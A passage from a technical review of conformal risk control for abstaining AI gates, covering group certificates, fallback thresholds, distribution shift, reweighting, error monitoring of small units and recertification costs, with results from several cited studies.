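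Searching makes such cases more common because it favours thresholds that only just pass. The published results can't separate the two causes, but they show that a stricter test helps. Adding a node that duplicated the root halved the allowance for each test. Violations for Qwen then fell from 11.0% to 5.4%, while coverage fell only from 0.849 to 0.830.

### What a parent's certificate covers

As with any merged certificate, an answer served by a parent node is covered only by the average for everything that node serves.

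The fallback can also weaken the claim for a group that passed its own test. Suppose that a leaf answers 200 questions under its own threshold with an 8% error rate, and that its parent answers another 100 from the same group with a 30% error rate. The parent serves 900 questions from other groups with 60 errors, so its overall rate is 9%. Both nodes meet the limit, but the first group's overall error rate is

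(16 + 30) / 300 = 15.3%

HG-CRC's guarantee covers the two nodes' answers separately, so it doesn't rule this out. An operator who needs a limit that covers all the answers served to a certified group should apply only that group's own threshold and keep the fallback for groups without certificates.

With that restriction, falling back, like merging, suits groups whose errors are about as frequent and harmful as their neighbours'. It is a poor choice for a group that the data have already shown to be above the limit.

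### Reporting an estimate without a certificate

Li and Yu separate the action that a patient receives from the claim that the evidence supports. Their method, HC-ROCP, starts with a classifier's probabilities for an image x and chooses a list S of possible diagnoses. The list determines an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. The method picks the list that minimises

ρ(S) − β p(S | x) + γ p(severe | x) × 1{the action for S is harmful}

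Here ρ(S) is a cautious estimate of the loss from the best action for that list. The β term rewards lists that are likely to contain the true diagnosis, and the γ term penalises harmful actions on images that look severe. With γ = 0, the method reduces to an earlier one, ROCP. Clinicians specified the loss for each action and which actions counted as harmful.

On COVID-19 chest X-rays, a severe-action error means taking no action for a patient with any of three abnormal diagnoses. Averaged over ten splits of the calibration data, ROCP made this error in 4.68% of severe cases and HC-ROCP in 0.54%. The average loss on the clinicians' scale rose from 0.391 with ROCP to 1.181 with HC-ROCP, because avoiding these errors meant acting unnecessarily more often. Always taking the safest action would have given an average loss of 2.935.

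The penalty may not explain the whole reduction. The two methods also used their calibration data differently, and HC-ROCP's lists were longer, averaging 1.73 diagnoses instead of 1.02. Low error didn't require the new penalty, since an existing risk-control method reached 0.30% at a loss of 1.360.

HC-ROCP tests many combinations of β and γ and labels the chosen policy according to the strongest standard it meets. Each standard applies to severe-action errors and also to how often the list contains the true diagnosis. For errors, the standards are:

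| Label | Requirement for errors | Result at a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence | The corrected Clopper–Pearson bound is within the limit | No policy on any of the three datasets |
| Expected-risk | (errors + 1) / (cases + 1) is within the limit | COVID-19: 3/367, or 0.8% |
| Empirical | The observed error rate is within the limit | Diabetic eye disease: no errors in 65 cases |
| Infeasible fallback | No policy meets the standards above | None |

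Only the first label is a certificate. The eye-disease policy fails the second standard because adding one error gives an error rate of 1/66, or 1.5%. Even the second standard is weak. A policy with no errors in 99 cases would meet it at a 1% limit, but a policy with a true error rate of 2% would make no errors in 99 cases about 14% of the time. Choosing among hundreds of policies makes such a lucky result more likely.

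At a 5% limit, the global claims passed for COVID-19 and for ISIC 2019, the skin-lesion dataset, but not for eye disease. The COVID-19 policy made two errors in 366 severe cases, and its upper bound was 4.69%. It was the same policy that had failed certification at 1%, so a patient would get the same recommendation at either limit, and only the claim about the policy would change.

A descriptive estimate makes most sense when a person still makes the final decision and would be worse off without any information. "No errors in 65 severe cases" is more useful to a clinician than a label such as "empirical", because it shows how little data there is. A descriptive estimate is a poor basis for letting a gate act without human review when errors are serious.

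### Keeping the global claim

On ISIC 2019, Li and Yu certified the global claim at 5% but refused the claim for squamous-cell carcinoma, for which they had only 42 cases. The refusal doesn't affect the global certificate, because the correction for multiple tests already includes every subgroup claim they meant to test. It also doesn't change how the policy treats patients with squamous-cell carcinoma, since their diagnosis isn't known when the policy acts and it therefore couldn't abstain for them as a group.

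The global claim is weak evidence about those patients. Carcinomas made up 42 of the 344 severe cases in the safety data, or about 12%. Under a 5% limit on the average, the policy could therefore send up to 41% of carcinomas to routine follow-up if it made no such errors on melanomas. Although the carcinoma subgroup failed the test, its own data give a tighter upper bound of 21.6%. An operator who withholds a subgroup claim should say so wherever the global claim appears, or readers may assume that the global claim covers the subgroup.

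Basu similarly combines an aggregate guarantee with informal monitoring of each intent, for systems with 10 to 20 intents and ordinary amounts of data. The strongest argument for this approach is the difference in coverage on MASSIVE, 94% compared with about 18%. Gate errors also do little harm for many of the requests in Basu's setting, such as those about the weather.

A small intent can fail completely without breaking the guarantee. The smallest intent on MASSIVE supplied 32 of the 549 calibration examples. If the gate served every request with that intent and got them all wrong, that would add only 5.8 percentage points to the joint error, which is capped at 10%.

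Monitoring can catch a failure that large with much less data than a certificate needs. Suppose that a reviewer checks 20 served answers from each intent and flags any intent with three or more errors:

| True error rate of the intent | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 15% | 60% |
| 30% | 96% |

The check finds most intents with very high error rates but misses 40% of those with an error rate of 15%, so an unflagged intent may still be over the limit. If the reviewer flags an intent, the operator can abstain on it without violating Basu's aggregate guarantee, because abstaining more can only lower joint error.

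## Keeping certificates valid after deployment

A certificate applies to the gate that the operator tested, on traffic like the certification sample. Changes to either can end it:

| Change | How the operator can notice | What restores the claim |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or confidence score | Version records | New certification of the new version |
| Groups redrawn after the operator saw the results | Only the dates in the records | Fresh certification data for the new groups |
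| Extra tests on the same certification data | More tests on record than the error allowance covers | Fresh data, or a correction planned in advance |
| New mix of groups | Counts of served requests, without labels | Nothing needed for unmerged groups; reweighting or fresh labels for merged ones |
| Different inputs within a group | Sometimes a change in scores or input features | Reweighting if the change is known, otherwise fresh labels |
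| Same inputs, different right answers | Only labelled outcomes | Fresh labels |

### Changes to the gate and its groups

Even a new prompt can invalidate a threshold, and an operator can't safely judge from the wording alone which edits will. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this with Qwen3-4B on science questions, at a 10% error limit. When the model was prompted to reason step by step, 20.3% of the answers accepted under the old threshold were wrong. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt lowered that to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. With a more formally worded prompt, the error rate was 7.8%, and recalibration made no difference.

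The paper's explanation for the failure is that the reasoning prompt made the model less confident. That would explain why fewer answers passed the old threshold, but not why those answers were wrong more often. Answers with the same score must also have become more likely to be wrong.

The paper recommends recalibrating after compressing a model to lower numerical precision. With a new threshold at each precision, average error stayed below 10% for all three models, but Gemma's coverage fell from 29.4% to 5.8% at the lowest precision. The experiment didn't apply the old thresholds to the compressed models, so it doesn't measure the harm from skipping recalibration.

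Redrawing groups after seeing the certification results is harder to detect because the new certificates can look normal. Suppose 20 groups each have 20 served certification examples and a true error rate of 12%, above the 10% limit. By chance, about six groups will have at most one error. If the operator merges those six, the merged group will have about 120 examples and four errors, which is enough to pass at a failure level of 0.0125 even though its true error rate is still 12%.

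### A new mix of groups

Suppose that a gate has one global certificate with a 10% limit. One group has a 4% error rate and another has 20%:

| Shares of served traffic | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.90 × 4% + 0.10 × 20% = 5.6% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 × 4% + 0.50 × 20% = 12% |

The gate exceeds its limit once the second group makes up more than 37.5% of served traffic, even though neither group's error rate has changed. A separate certificate for the first group would still hold, because it depends only on requests within that group. The second group should not have received a certificate under either traffic mix.

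*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* measured the effect of a changed difficulty mix on ARC Challenge. The calibration data had equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, while the test data had 17% easy, 33% medium and 50% hard. The table gives the share of trials in which observed error exceeded 10%. The difficulty groups were based on the model's own confidence in the first two columns and on another model's confidence in the last two.

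| Model | Global gate, own confidence | Separate thresholds, own confidence | Global gate, other model's confidence | Separate thresholds, other model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% | 36% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 39% | 7% |

The 47% refers to the gate's overall error, not the error in any one group. Under the global gate, the group that most often exceeded the limit did so in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix.

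The new mix doesn't account for all of the failures, because the global gate exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials even without it. Separate thresholds were also more cautious. Qwen's average error was 3.4% with them and 9.9% with the global gate, so they probably prevented some failures by having the model answer fewer questions.

A certificate can also become needlessly strict. In another test, a gate with a threshold calibrated on hard questions answered none of the easy ones. Recalibrating on easy questions would have let it answer all of them with a 0.8% error rate.

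### More out-of-scope requests on CLINC150

Some groups can't have their own unit because the gate can't identify their members. Out-of-scope requests, for example, fit none of CLINC150's 150 intents, so assigning them any of those intents is an error. If these requests become more common, they change the traffic inside units based on predicted intents, and even an unmerged unit's certificate can fail.

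Priye and colleagues tested this with five models and a precision target of 0.90. Out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test data, so the problem exists in the benchmark itself. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share to 30%:

| Policy at 30% out-of-scope | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 0.753 | – |
| Exact reweighting | 0.935 | 0.455 |
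| Estimated reweighting | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Reweighting makes the old certification data resemble the new traffic. If out-of-scope examples make up 6.25% of the old data and 30% of the new traffic, each needs a weight of 0.30/0.0625 = 4.8, and each in-scope example needs 0.70/0.9375 ≈ 0.75. Priye and colleagues applied exact weights by rejection sampling, which randomly discards examples until the proportions are right. With these weights, the sampling keeps every out-of-scope example and about 16% of the others, so 1,000 labels become about 208. The gate must therefore certify harder traffic with far fewer labels, which helps explain the low coverage.

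Exact reweighting requires knowing the new share of out-of-scope requests, which an operator usually has to estimate. The estimated version, which used a classifier trained to tell old traffic from new, served more requests but missed the precision target. Both versions assume that out-of-scope requests have become more common but are otherwise unchanged.

### The same requests with different right answers

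A provider might change the date format that its booking tool accepts. Some calls that used to work would then fail, even though users sent the same requests and the model wrote the same calls.

Input weights can't detect this. Write p(x) for the frequency of a served input x and e(x) for its chance of error. The reweighted error rate is

Σ p_old(x) × [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] × e_old(x)

If the error rate on individual inputs has changed but the distribution of inputs has not, every ratio in the brackets is 1, and the calculation returns the old error rate. The true rate is now Σ p_old(x) × e_new(x), and the old labels contain no information about e_new.

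Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning a share of the models' confident, correct outcomes into errors while leaving the inputs unchanged. After a 5% change, recertification with fresh labels brought precision to 0.913 and coverage to 0.517, roughly half its previous level. After a 10% change, no repetition certified anything.

More labels probably wouldn't have helped in the second case. If one in ten confident answers becomes wrong, and the confidence score doesn't separate those answers from the rest, even the highest-scoring answers have an error rate of at least 10%. The gate should then abstain, and the operator needs to repair the model or the score.

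### Groups and inputs missing from the certification data

The appearance of a new group is an extreme change in the mix of groups. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) studied two detectors, one for faulty machines from their sound and one for AI-generated images. They first ran a simulation with six groups, calibrating on three and testing on the other three. A valid procedure should exceed the error limit in at most 10% of trials. The Clopper–Pearson and betting bounds exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials, compared with at most 1% when every group appeared in both the calibration and test samples.

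Results on real data depended on which groups were missing. At a 40% error limit, one version of the machine detector failed in 63% of trials when the unseen machines included valves, and in none otherwise. For the generated-image detector at a 20% limit, the overall failure rate rose only from 0% to 6%. But it failed every time the three hardest generators were all unseen, and never when at most one of them was. These detectors were deliberately simple, and the machine detector served almost nothing at limits of 20% or below.

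Zhou and Wang also tried applying the strictest threshold from any calibration group to all inputs. In the simulation at a 10% limit, this reduced the Clopper–Pearson failures from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 0.62 to 0.02. It also gives no guarantee for an unseen group, which could be harder than all the others. When the gate can recognise a new group, such as a newly added tool, the operator can abstain on it until it has its own certificate. An image detector usually can't identify which generator made an image, so the operator usually can't do this for a new generator.

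Separate thresholds can also fail when familiar groups change in appearance. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) calibrated three vision-language models on photographs and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes. At a 90% target, the models' prediction sets contained the right label about 86% of the time on average, but coverage was below 70% for 10% to 12% of classes, and for the worst it was zero. With 50 sketches per class, sampling noise alone would put almost no class below 70%.

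Using photographs to set a separate threshold for each class didn't help with the sketches. These thresholds correlated only weakly (0.09 to 0.20) with the ones the sketches required. Accuracy on photographs was also a poor predictor of which classes would fail. Using labelled sketches for every class raised the worst class's coverage to about 75%, still below the target.

Fresh labels can't help much if the model can no longer tell the classes apart. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) reports this problem in models moved from magnified skin images to ordinary clinical photographs. Two methods for protecting the worst class produced prediction sets that listed nearly all five diagnoses. A gate that relied on such a model would have to abstain on most cases.

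### Why monitoring a small group is slow

An operator can label a sample of live traffic and look for a rise in errors. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction for repeated testing. When 2.5% of confident correct outcomes became errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

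A single unit gets far fewer labels than the whole gate. Suppose a gate serves 10,000 answers a day, the operator labels a random 5% of them, and one unit supplies 1% of the traffic. That unit gets five labels a day on average. Its error rate is normally 5%, and the operator wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over 40 checks, which allows 0.125% per check.

An alarm set at 15 or more errors in 120 labels catches a rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% about 81% of the time. But collecting 120 labels from the unit takes 24 days, and in that time it serves 2,400 answers, about 360 of them wrong. If the same rise affected the whole gate, 120 labels would arrive in about six hours. A rise from 5% to 7.5% would trigger the alarm only about 4% of the time, however long the labels took to arrive.

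Labelling every answer from this unit would produce 120 labels in just over a day. Doing this for many small units would be expensive, and it wouldn't help if the right answers became known only weeks later.

### Requiring evidence that the gate is still safe

A gate that relies on an alarm keeps serving until there is evidence of harm. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, reverse this with Drift2Act, a system that uses a continuous risk certificate. Drift2Act labels a random sample from a recent window of traffic and calculates an upper bound on the error rate that, with a chosen probability, holds at every step. The system serves normally while the bound is within the limit. If the bound exceeds the limit, perhaps only because there are too few labels, the system abstains and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier model.

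They tested Drift2Act on three streams with changing data and a 20% error limit:

| Stream | Violations, alarms only | Violations, same controller without the certificate | Violations, Drift2Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from different hospitals | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Images in different visual styles | 63 | 11 | 1 |
| Photographs with simulated changes | 52 | 8 | 0 |

The alarm-only system took no action after an alarm, so its high counts are unsurprising. The controller without the certificate is a fairer comparison. Drift2Act detected changes no sooner than that controller but recovered faster. On the hospital images, recovery took 62 steps instead of 98, while total operating cost rose from 18.7 to 24.6 units.

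The certificate limits the average error in a recent window, so it doesn't protect each group. On the images in different styles, the worst group's error rate rose as high as 39%. Lamaakal and colleagues allow for sampling within each group, but a small unit then has too few labels. At five labels a day, a unit needs six days to collect the 29 error-free examples required for even one test at a 10% limit and a failure level of 0.05. In a window that long, several good days can mask a recent drop in accuracy.

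### Recertifying with fresh labels

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* gives an idea of how many fresh labels an operator might need for one global threshold. After moving Llama-3.1-8B from MMLU-Pro to the easier ARC Challenge, a gate calibrated only on new labels answered:

| New labels | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
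| Coverage | 0% | 28% | 56% | 68% | 70% |

With 500 new labels, coverage matched the model's usual level on ARC. Adding the old data reduced coverage to 42%, because the old questions were harder than the new ones and made the threshold too strict. If they had been easier, pooling could have made the threshold too lenient. The old labels are still useful for planning, as are labels from another deployment.

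Fresh labels also have to be accurate. When the researchers randomly reversed 5% of Qwen's calibration labels, coverage fell from 85% to 57%, but observed error stayed within the limit in every trial. Random mistakes are fairly safe here because most answers are correct, so most reversals add apparent errors. A reviewer who approves answers too readily hides errors instead. If the true error rate is 12% and the reviewer misses a third of the errors, the measured error rate will be 8%.

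Each round of recertification is another chance to issue a false certificate. If an operator recertifies every month with fresh data and δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one false certificate in a year could be as high as 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%. The operator can either state that the guarantee applies to each month separately or divide δ among the 12 rounds. For a single unit with a 10% limit, dividing δ raises the minimum number of error-free examples in each round from 29 to 53.
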